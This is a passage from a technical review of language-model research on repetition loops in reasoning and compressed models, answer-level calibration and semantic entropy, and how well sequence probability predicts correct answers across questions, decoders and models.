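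Pipis and colleagues trained one model on walks that sometimes explored wrong paths. At a temperature of 1, the model's walks averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner, and it solved 72 percent of the puzzles within the token limit. The OpenThinker3 models rarely looped at high temperatures but still wrote longer responses than their teacher. On the letter-pairing problem, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 increased the number of the student's continuations that contained a useful insight from one to eight out of 50, compared with 32 for the teacher.

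When a model hasn't learned the right step, a higher temperature reduces looping without correcting the underlying error. It works much better when the model's errors are small. On the puzzles with five equally good first choices, the trained model's walks at a temperature of 1 were about as long as a perfect learner's.

### Compressed models

Compression can increase repetition without much effect on the usual measures of quality. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied pruning, which removes parts of a network to reduce the computing resources it needs. They had a Llama model continue Wikipedia text, without chains of reasoning, before and after pruning. With greedy decoding, the share of outputs dominated by repetition rose from 26.6 percent to about 63 percent, even though the pruned models had been trained further to repair the damage. With nucleus sampling, it rose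 from 5.9 percent to between 12 and 15 percent.

Lee and colleagues then compared ways of retraining a pruned model. Under nucleus sampling, repetition fell from 7.3 percent with standard distillation to 0.6 percent with their combined method. Average accuracy on a set of tasks hardly changed, at 60.9 percent against 60.4 percent. Perplexity rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.1, so choosing between the two models by perplexity would have meant picking the one that repeated itself over ten times as often.

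They also found that many loops depend on very few tokens. In the unpruned model, they replaced the first two tokens of each loop with choices from the model's top two candidates, then let the model continue. Repetition under greedy decoding fell from 26.6 percent to 10.8 percent, so the top candidates had often included tokens that avoided the loop.

### Provider advice and closed models

Model providers generally advise against greedy decoding for reasoning. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) lists recommended temperatures of 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B and 1 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B, and says that such advice is partly meant to prevent loops. In its *Gemini 3 developer guide*, Google strongly recommends a temperature of 1 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on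 complex mathematics and reasoning. This warning is good evidence that closed models can also loop, but Google doesn't say how often they do.

Duan and colleagues did measure some closed models, using the providers' default settings. Their LoopBench test has 700 tasks designed to provoke loops, such as calculating a square root to hundreds of digits or listing every move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. With reasoning turned on, Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5.3 percent of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 on 4.7 percent, almost always by repeating digits. The 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model looped on 50 percent. Both closed models looped slightly more with reasoning turned off. Neither looped on the 2025 AIME problems or on 200 graduate-level questions, so their rates in everyday use are probably much lower than on LoopBench.

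Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Larger distilled Qwen models did loop less, with the rate falling from 62 percent at 7 billion parameters to 50 percent at 32 billion, but the newer Qwen3 models stayed close to 30 percent at every size. Duan and colleagues used different tasks, sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and penalised repetition during decoding, so size could still matter under greedy decoding.

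Paying customers have also encountered loops. A developer reported in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, that 3 to 5 percent of requests ended in endless reasoning loops when more than 100 were sent at once. This figure comes from one customer and one workload. In these cases, the model used up its token limit, and the software returned the unfinished reasoning as if it were the answer.

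As with recent Claude models, outsiders can't repeat the temperature experiment on newer Gemini models. Google ignores temperature, top-p and top-k settings from Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards, and *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* still tells developers to remove them. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that model also rejects frequency and presence penalties, which are commonly used to reduce loops by making tokens less likely once they have appeared. Researchers can still count loops at the default settings, but they can't tell whether a model that rarely loops has learned the hard steps or depends on its provider's decoder.

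## Calibration measurements of answer probabilities

A model stuck in a repetition loop gives nearly every token a high probability without producing an answer. Most responses contain an answer, so researchers can compare the model's confidence in it with the model's accuracy. A model is *calibrated* if the two match, so that, for example, answers it gives a 70 percent probability are right 70 percent of the time. Testing this requires the probability of an answer, which differs from the probability of the words that express it.

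### Wordings and answers

Asked for the capital of France, a model could reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose it gives these wordings probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.25, and gives "Lyon" the remaining 0.30. The most probable wording is then wrong, although the model will answer Paris 70 percent of the time. In general, the probability of an answer c to a question x is the sum over all the wordings s that express it:

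P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x)

Sequence probability and perplexity apply to a single wording. A low sequence probability may mean that the model spreads probability over different answers, or just over many phrasings of the same answer.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) is an early account of how a correct answer can lose probability to other wordings of the same answer. Researchers often tested models on multiple-choice questions by taking the most probable option as the model's answer. If the right option was "computer", the model might have put much of its probability on "PC", which wasn't on the list. The paper's correction adjusts each option's score for how likely that option is in the task regardless of the specific question.

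A follow-up, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), points out that this competition can change the model's choice only if strings outside the list have more total probability than the gap between the top two options. In the example above, with "Paris" and "Lyon" as the options, the gap is 0.05 and the other two wordings together have a probability of 0.45, so counting them reverses the choice.

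Nobody can list every wording of an open-ended answer, but sampling gives an estimate of the wordings' total probability. If 35 of 50 sampled responses give Paris as the answer, in any wording, the estimate is 70 percent.

### Base models and post-trained models

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, used this kind of sampling to test for *semantic calibration*, meaning calibration of answers regardless of wording. They showed each model five example questions with answers, then sampled 50 responses to a new question at temperature 1. They grouped the responses by meaning, using a second language model where simple text matching wasn't enough. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence and counted the model as correct if that group's answer matched the reference answer.

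More than 650 experiments covered open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The mathematics questions came from GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and the factual questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The models had to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after a chain of reasoning.

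Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Post-trained models were often overconfident, and reasoning upset the calibration of both kinds of model on mathematics. These are the calibration errors of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2, where 0.02 means that confidence and accuracy differed by roughly two percentage points on average:

| Model and answer style | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
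|---|---|---|---|
| Base, phrase | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, reasoning | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Post-trained, phrase | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, reasoning | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.95 is only possible if a model gives nearly the same answer every time and is almost always wrong. The test may have contributed to the high error. Qwen models sometimes reasoned when told to give only the answer, and the researchers discarded phrase answers longer than about 15 characters, so the remaining answers may have been unusually bad.

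Larger base models were no better calibrated than smaller ones, although earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improved with size. A small model can answer few questions correctly and still be calibrated if its sampled answers differ often enough.

A poorly calibrated model can still give good answers. Base models that reasoned were *under*confident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, even when many of the 50 samples disagreed with it. If 60 percent of the samples for each question give the most common answer, and that answer is always right, the calibration error is 0.40 even though the most common answer is 100 percent accurate.

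Training on preferences may be the part of post-training that harms calibration. Among three related Mistral models with seven billion parameters, the base model and a version trained to imitate example responses were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further to favour responses that people or other models had preferred, was much less well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues first attributed the problem to reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn rewards, but in the conference version of their paper they refer more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures".

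*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1. Chatbot users nearly always interact with a tuned model through a chat template, the hidden formatting that marks whose turn it is in a conversation. Adding this template raised the error by another 2.7 points.

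### Why training on text might calibrate answers

It is surprising that base models are calibrated at the level of answers, because the training objective isn't defined in terms of answers. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by considering a model that is 70 percent confident in its most probable answer on some questions but gets only 60 percent of them right. Such a model could lower its training loss by multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by 6/7 and of everything else by 4/3, which would bring its confidence down to 60 percent.

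This adjustment lowers the log-probability of the correct text by 0.154 when the favourite answer is right and raises it by 0.288 when the favourite is wrong. The average gain is 0.4 × 0.288 − 0.6 × 0.154, or about 0.023 per question, regardless of how many wordings each answer has. Training should therefore close the gap if the model can learn to make the adjustment.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved the link between calibration and loss. Let c be the model's confidence and a its accuracy on questions with that confidence. If we multiply the probability of every wording of the favourite by eᵗ and rescale, the average loss changes by

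ln(1 − c + c eᵗ) − a t

The slope of this curve at t = 0 is c − a. If c and a differ, some adjustment lowers the loss, and if they are equal, none does, because the curve is convex. So a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment of this kind, chosen separately for each level of confidence, would reduce its loss on them. The theorem applies to any model and any way of grouping outputs, and a more general version covers models that are only nearly calibrated.

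The rest of the explanation is conjecture. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training makes every improvement that is easy to learn. This seems reasonable for a base model, but existing proofs support only weaker versions of the claim.

Nakkiran and colleagues also conjecture that the adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answer before it starts writing. The decoder picks one token at a time, so making "Paris" answers rarer may require changing the probability of "The" or "It's" at the start of the response. For each possible next token, the model would have to multiply the token's probability by 1 + (eᵗ − 1)g and rescale, where g is the chance that a response continuing with that token will end in the favourite answer. They proved that a small circuit can do this calculation given g, but not that real models can work out g or that training would produce the circuit.

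This would explain why reasoning breaks calibration. For calibration, a model only has to predict its own answer, whether or not that answer is right. It can easily predict that it will name Paris as the capital of France, but it usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

To test the idea, the researchers trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, directly from a GSM8K question, the answers each model would give in each style. The models tended to be well calibrated in the styles where the add-ons predicted their answers accurately. However, there were only 15 combinations of model and style, and most of the badly calibrated ones involved reasoning, so some other effect of reasoning could be responsible.

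The argument applies to models trained to predict text similar to the test questions and answers. Training on preferences or rewards has a different objective, so it may leave a gap between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate, since the birthday theorem sets a minimum error rate for base models whose probabilities match their training text well.

### Semantic entropy

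Researchers had already grouped answers by meaning to detect mistakes. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) looked for confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so the model may give a different answer if asked again. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes named G12D instead.

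Their measure is the entropy of the probabilities of answers, instead of wordings:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

In the Paris example, the entropy over the four wordings is 1.38, while the semantic entropy over the two answers is 0.61. If the fourth wording had also named Paris, the entropy over wordings would still be 1.38, but the semantic entropy would be zero.

To estimate semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if a language model classified each as implying the other. They then adjusted the answers' probabilities for length and added them up within each group. Simply counting the answers in each group worked about as well, so the method can also be used with models whose probabilities aren't available.

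"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" evaluates six post-trained models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. It uses AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty over the meanings of sampled answers, averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over their wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

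The method can group answers incorrectly. For example, when a model gave the launch date of a British television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method treated these as conflicting answers and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

Later comparisons mostly confirm that meanings are more informative than wordings, but semantic entropy no longer looks like the best detector. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.760 on biomedical questions and 0.702 on a second medical set, compared with 0.662 and 0.622 for sequence probability. On the test questions used in *BEACON* (2026), it scored only 0.595, while a detector that combined it with 30 other features reached 0.825. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* describes a method that needs only one response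 and that beat semantic entropy in 72 percent of head-to-head comparisons. The gap between 0.595 and 0.790 suggests that scores depend heavily on the choice of models and questions.

A high AUROC does not imply good calibration. If a model is 99 percent confident in every right answer and 98 percent confident in every wrong one, its AUROC is perfect, but none of the answers it gives 98 percent confidence are correct. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) argue that work in this area has concentrated on ranking answers and neglected calibration.

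### Frontier models

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report included calibration curves, but *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) found no calibration metrics in the reports it surveyed for later models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Outside researchers have had to measure calibration from sampled answers or from the confidence a model states when asked.

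Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, did both for five commercial models, with 50 responses per question. They avoided a bias in the usual method, which finds the most common answer and measures its share in the same samples. An answer that comes first partly by luck will have an inflated share, so they used half of the samples to choose the answer and the other half to measure how common it was. These are their results on SimpleQA:

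| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error from agreement | Calibration error from stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 23% | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.51 | 0.60 |

Agreement gave the smaller error in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, but none of the models was close to calibrated by either measure. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the errors from agreement ranged from 0.44 to 0.67. These errors are far larger than those of the open base models, which fits the idea that post-training damages calibration. But nobody outside the companies can check how much of the error comes from post-training, because they don't have access to the base versions of these commercial models.

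More capable models can also repeat the same answer more consistently than their accuracy justifies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 48 graduate-level science questions. On average, 94 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's answers to a question agreed, but its most common answer was right only 58 percent of the time. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 63 percent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.24, compared with 0.35 for Opus. The difference in accuracy amounts to two or three of the 48 questions, so the evidence for overconfidence is stronger than the evidence for how the two models rank.

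Stated confidence is a different kind of evidence from answer probabilities because the model generates it as text. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98 percent confidence but was right about 82 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence it needed was easy to find and slightly overconfident when that evidence was surrounded by irrelevant material.

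*ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort and about 0.12 at standard and high effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, but the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's previous generation. Since the Brier score also depends on accuracy, these differences may partly reflect how many questions each model got right.

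Calibration and ranking can diverge widely in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling. Its forecasts averaged 62 percent for the 87 conjectures that were clearly stated and still open, but it settled nine of them, or 10 percent, with proofs checked in the proof assistant Lean.

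The forecasts still had an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled three of the eight conjectures it gave an 80 to 89 percent chance of settling, and two of the 42 it gave a 50 to 59 percent chance. A mathematician could have used the forecasts to decide what to try first, but not to predict how many problems the model would solve. The model made these predictions before any attempt, and it had selected problems it was optimistic about solving, so we can infer little from the result about its confidence in a finished answer.

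### Confident errors from calibrated models

Calibration is an average over a chosen set of questions. Suppose a model is 70 percent confident on 100 history questions and 100 law questions, and gets 90 of the history questions and 50 of the law questions right. It is perfectly calibrated on the whole set, but a lawyer who relies on it will get wrong answers half the time, rather than the 30 percent its confidence implies. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a base model should be calibrated on each subject separately if it can recognise the subject and predict its own answers. It could still be miscalibrated on subtler groups of questions, such as those with or without a false premise.

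A calibrated model's confidence scores can be useless for deciding which answers to check. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 70 percent and is right 70 percent of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5.

Because calibration is measured as an average, a calibrated model can also be confidently wrong. If it answers 1,000 questions with 95 percent confidence, about 50 of the answers will be wrong, and these may well be on questions where its training text repeats a popular mistake. Asking again won't reveal such an error, because the model has learned the misconception and will repeat it. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy can't detect errors of this kind, and *Semantic Energy* (2025) notes that five samples with the same wrong meaning have a semantic entropy of zero, just like five right ones.

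*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that for about 12 percent of the false answers from a post-trained Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, all ten samples were identical. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration itself to fail across TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, because the right answers are unlike the text that a base model learned to predict.

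Developers can try to reduce these errors through training. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards a model when its right answers agree with one another and its wrong answers differ, which makes agreement a better sign of correctness. But the reward depends on an answer key, so if the key contains a misconception, training would make the model repeat it more consistently.

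## Scored-answer studies of whether likelier outputs are more often right

Measuring agreement between answers takes many samples per question, but sequence probability needs only one response, because the model calculates the probabilities as it writes. Several research groups have scored responses as right or wrong and checked whether the more probable ones were right more often. This was often true when they compared responses to different questions, but the results were much less consistent when they compared responses to the same question or compared decoders.

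### The four-level study

Zenn and Geiping ran the broadest of these studies. They tested 14 open models (their paper gives the number as 12 in one place, but lists 14), including base and post-trained versions, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. Each model answered up to 500 questions from each of six benchmarks: MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (here abstract algebra, anatomy and astronomy), MedQA (medical exam questions), HumanEval (short Python programs) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a required format).

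They used eight decoders. Four work one token at a time: low-temperature sampling, top-k, nucleus sampling and epsilon sampling (which removes every token below a fixed probability). The other four look for responses that are probable as a whole: beam search, best-of-N (which draws N responses and keeps the most probable one) and two versions of power sampling (which makes likely responses even likelier).

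To save computing time, Zenn and Geiping limited responses to 3,072 tokens and turned off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning. When they turned it on, the models often ran out of tokens before answering, and accuracy generally fell on three of the six benchmarks. The main results therefore come from fairly small models writing fairly short solutions.

### Answers to different questions

Zenn and Geiping first tested, for each combination of model, decoder and benchmark, whether the model's more probable responses were more often right. For post-trained models they usually were, with minor exceptions. The correlation was strongest on MATH500, where base models also showed it clearly. The choice of decoder made little difference, except that beam search was often an outlier.

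Base models had negative correlations on IFEval, many of them large, so their likelier responses were more often wrong. Zenn and Geiping suggest that these models had seen little instruction-following text in training, or could not distinguish likely responses that followed the formatting rules from likely ones that didn't. Some instructions also require unusual text. A model told to write a paragraph without commas has to avoid a very common token, which would tend to lower the probability it assigns to a correct response. Post-trained models had small positive correlations on the same benchmark.

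Base models did worse here, which surprised Zenn and Geiping because these models are generally considered better calibrated. However, Nakkiran and colleagues had found good calibration in base models only when the models answered directly, while most of Zenn and Geiping's prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues' measure also covered every wording of an answer, whereas sequence probability covers only one text.

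### How binning inflates the correlation

Zenn and Geiping sorted the responses by log-probability, divided them into ten equal groups, and correlated the groups' average log-probabilities with their accuracies. This makes the correlations look stronger than the underlying relationship, because averaging removes most of the variation between individual responses.

Suppose accuracy rises steadily from 30 percent for the least probable responses to 70 percent for the most probable. The correlation between a response's probability rank and whether it is right is then only 0.23, and the AUROC is 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. If 500 such responses are binned by rank into ten groups of 50, the correlation between the groups' average rank and their accuracy will be about 0.86, and with many more responses it will approach 1. A binned correlation close to 1 therefore means that accuracy rises steadily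 from group to group, but it gives little information about how far to trust any single response.

Zenn and Geiping also calculated Spearman's rank correlation for the individual responses. The pattern across models and benchmarks was the same, but the values were less extreme. Rank correlations have a complication of their own when one of the two quantities can only be right or wrong. If a is the share of right answers and no two responses have the same probability, then

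ρ = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3a(1 − a))

Even if every right answer is more probable than every wrong one, the rank correlation ρ between probability and correctness reaches only 0.87 at 50 percent accuracy and 0.52 at 90 percent. Zenn and Geiping give the maximum as √0.5, or 0.71, which is too low. Two benchmarks with different accuracies can therefore have different rank correlations even if probability separates right from wrong answers equally well on both.

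This matters for another of their findings, that the link between probability and correctness was stronger where accuracy was higher. Across benchmarks, models and decoders, the correlation between accuracy and the strength of the link was 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. Part of this trend could be a statistical effect, because groups with very few right answers give noisier results. With 500 responses and an AUROC of 0.63, the binned correlation would be about 0.86 at 50 percent accuracy but only about 0.58 at 5 percent. But this effect can't explain why some base models had negative correlations. The data points also cluster by benchmark, so the trend depends largely on differences between six benchmarks, and these may involve much besides accuracy.

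### Sequence probability as an error detector

Researchers who build error detectors make the same comparison between questions, but usually report the AUROC. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 methods on trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). These are the AUROCs of three methods for two of the models, which had to answer without reasoning first:

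| Model and method | TriviaQA | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, sequence probability | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, perplexity | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-4B, agreement between samples | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, sequence probability | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement between samples | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

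For Qwen3-4B, sequence probability (the probability of a single answer) was a strong detector of errors on trivia, a weak one on mathematics and no better than chance on programming. The figures for mathematics and programming have standard errors of about 0.04 to 0.05, so small differences within either task mean little. Ou and colleagues concluded that two methods based on agreement performed best overall. On trivia, where standard errors are below 0.01, agreement was far better than sequence probability for Llama-3.2-1B, but sequence probability was better for Qwen3-4B.

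The type of question also matters. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) describes a set of 539 factual questions, each written in several versions. One version has a single right answer, and another accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." GPT-5 judged the answers. These are the AUROCs of sequence probability:

| Model | One right answer | Several right answers |
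|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

A model that has learned both factions in the Civil War may give each a probability of 0.5. Either answer is right, but its probability is the same as that of a guess between two options. With N equally good answers, each can have a probability of at most 1/N. The two most accurate models lost the most, and *Why Don't You Know?* suggests this is because they have learned more of the valid answers. A smaller model that has learned only one would still give it a high probability.

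The GPT-4.1 figure for questions with one right answer is uncertain because the model got only 28 of the 539 wrong. It detected its errors much better when asked to state its confidence, with an AUROC of 0.92, but this also fell to 0.63 when several answers were valid.

A third version of each question left out a detail needed to answer it. The models produced a clarifying question at most 3.5 percent of the time. Otherwise they answered one interpretation of the question, typically with less uncertainty than when they got an ordinary question wrong. A model can therefore assign high probability to an answer based on an interpretation the user didn't intend.

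These figures can't be updated for OpenAI's newest models. *Why Don't You Know?* includes a smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, but only with methods that work from the text, because token probabilities aren't available for either model.

The earlier paper *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for using the probability of a single response. It scores a sampled response 0 if it is the most probable response and 1 otherwise, so the expected score is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the most probable response. If the score is instead the negative log-probability of the sampled response, the expected score is the entropy. Estimating entropy requires several samples, whereas greedy decoding gives a reasonable approximation of the most probable response in one attempt.

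They tested this on trivia, simple mathematics and questions from Google searches, using six models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The probability of the greedy response had an average AUROC of 0.721. The best competing method, a version of semantic entropy that used ten samples per question, scored 0.707. The gap is small, but generating one response takes far less compute than generating ten.

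Answer length had a large effect that the averages don't show. The AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.84 when the models answered in a short phrase, depending on the model and the scoring method, but only between 0.56 and 0.65 when they answered in a full sentence. Most words in a sentence such as "The novel was first published in 1925" could be replaced without changing the fact, and their probabilities obscure the probability of the date.

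### Response length

Hard questions probably need longer solutions, and longer texts have lower sequence probabilities. Sequence probability might therefore predict errors only because it tracks length.

Zenn and Geiping checked whether response length explains the link between probability and correctness by dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens, which ranks responses in the same order as perplexity. The rank correlations across questions hardly changed, so length can't explain most of the link. But when Ou and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, switching from sequence probability to perplexity reduced the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.45, so sequence probability may have predicted correctness there mainly because it reflects length.

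Dividing by length doesn't remove the influence of difficulty. A hard problem may make each step less predictable and the final answer more likely to be wrong. This is harmless when deciding which answers to check by hand, because answers to hard questions are the ones that need checking. But the probability may reflect the difficulty of the question more than whether the particular answer is right.

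Length can also distort the scoring. Many studies count an answer as right if it shares enough words with a reference answer. One common measure, ROUGE-L F1, penalises extra words as well as missing ones. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", one of its six words matches, and the score is 0.29. With the common threshold of 0.5, this correct answer counts as wrong. All else being equal, it also has a lower sequence probability than a one-word answer, so low sequence probability appears to predict an error that the model didn't make.

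Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, showed that mistakes in scoring answers can distort comparisons between detectors. Mistakes unrelated to a detector's confidence make its AUROC noisier and may pull it towards 0.5, but they don't favour one detector over another. If the mistakes and the confidence both depend on answer length, the AUROC can be systematically too high or too low. The study compared seven ways of scoring answers, using four models, four sets of questions and eight detectors. When answers were scored by word overlap, counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive with real detectors. When language models judged the answers, length ranked last.

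The language-model judges also agreed best with human labels for 450 answers. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend such judges, but warn that a judge may share biases with a detector if both use the same model.

Aichberger and colleagues' results may show the same pattern. For short answers from the base Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.82 when answers were scored by word overlap and 0.73 when a language model judged them. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell almost as much, from 0.80 to 0.72, so the change in scoring made both methods look weaker but did not change their order. The results in *Why Don't You Know?* should be less affected by this problem, because GPT-5 judged the answers and their lengths were similar across the versions of each question.

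### Several answers to one question

A detector that works well across questions may not help choose between answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers question A ten times, with log-probabilities near −20, and gets nine answers right. It answers question B ten times, with log-probabilities near −60, and gets one right. Suppose also that within each question, the right answers are no more probable than the wrong ones.

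Across all 20 answers, the correlation between log-probability and correctness is about 0.8 and the AUROC is about 0.90, but within either question the correlation is zero and the AUROC is 0.5.

Zenn and Geiping's results are similar to this example. They drew 32 responses to each question at a temperature of 0.25 and calculated a rank correlation for each question. The correlations were spread symmetrically around zero for both base and post-trained Qwen3 models. MATH500 was the only benchmark where the average was positive.

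We can conclude little from the spread itself, because with 32 responses and no real relationship, chance alone would give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.18. The same spread could appear whether probability carried no information within any question or had a real positive link to correctness on some questions and a real negative one on others. The low temperature probably also made the responses more alike than they would be at a temperature of 1, so their probabilities varied less and any real relationship would be harder to detect.

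The correlation tended to be more positive for questions that the model usually got right, although the ranges overlapped widely. This may be because the most probable responses follow the model's usual approach to a problem. When that approach works, less probable responses are more likely to contain a slip, but when it contains a mistake, a right answer has to depart from it and so may be less probable. Picking the most probable response would then help mainly on questions where a randomly chosen response is already likely to be right.

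*Self-consistency* samples several solutions and takes the most common answer. Zenn and Geiping found that giving more probable solutions more weight mostly reduced accuracy with low-temperature sampling. If the weights are raw sequence probabilities, a solution whose log-probability is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times as much weight, so one short solution can outvote all the others. Counting every solution equally avoids this problem and doesn't require access to the probabilities.

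### Changing the decoder

Users can make responses more probable by changing a decoder's settings or switching decoders. Zenn and Geiping first studied settings, comparing log-probability and accuracy at the two most extreme settings they had tried for each decoder, such as best-of-8 and best-of-32. The settings that produced more probable responses raised accuracy about as often as they lowered it. No decoder behaved consistently across models and benchmarks.

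These comparisons can detect only large or consistent effects. On a benchmark of 500 questions, an accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so some of the rises and falls may be chance. If a setting had no real effect on accuracy, we would expect roughly equal numbers of rises and falls. Comparing only the extremes would also miss a likelihood trap, in which quality rises with probability and then falls.

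Zenn and Geiping compared decoders against a baseline of low-temperature sampling at 0.25, giving each decoder its best setting, chosen after seeing the results. Many combinations were both more probable and more accurate than the baseline, particularly on MATH500, but many others were more probable and less accurate. No decoder reliably beat the baseline across benchmarks, even with settings chosen in hindsight. The two power-sampling methods consistently found more probable responses, but these weren't always more accurate.

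Beam search usually produced less probable responses than the baseline, even though it is designed to find probable ones. The software that Zenn and Geiping used adjusts beam search's scores for length, and beam search produced much longer responses than the other decoders. When probability was measured per token, many beam-search results changed from less probable to more probable than the baseline. The overall results remained mixed, with some comparisons shifting towards a positive link between probability and accuracy and others shifting away from one.

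The example of questions A and B helps explain why a link between probability and correctness across questions doesn't carry over to decoders. A different decoder could raise the log-probabilities from −20 to −10 on question A and from −60 to −50 on question B while accuracy stayed at 50 percent. The link exists because question A is easier than question B, and changing the decoder doesn't change how hard the questions are.

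### Comparisons between models

Researchers usually compare models by measuring their perplexity on the same human-written text. Models with lower perplexity usually perform better on tasks, as Jurafsky and Martin note in their textbook. One likely reason is that larger networks and more training data improve both. If so, perplexity would be a good guide to task performance when one model is much larger or trained on much more data than the other, and a weaker one when they differ in other ways, such as training method.

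Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, give an example of the second kind. They trained GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on science and AI that were not in its original training data. They trained one version normally and others with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much the model can learn from any single example. They then asked the models to write a Wikipedia article from its title.

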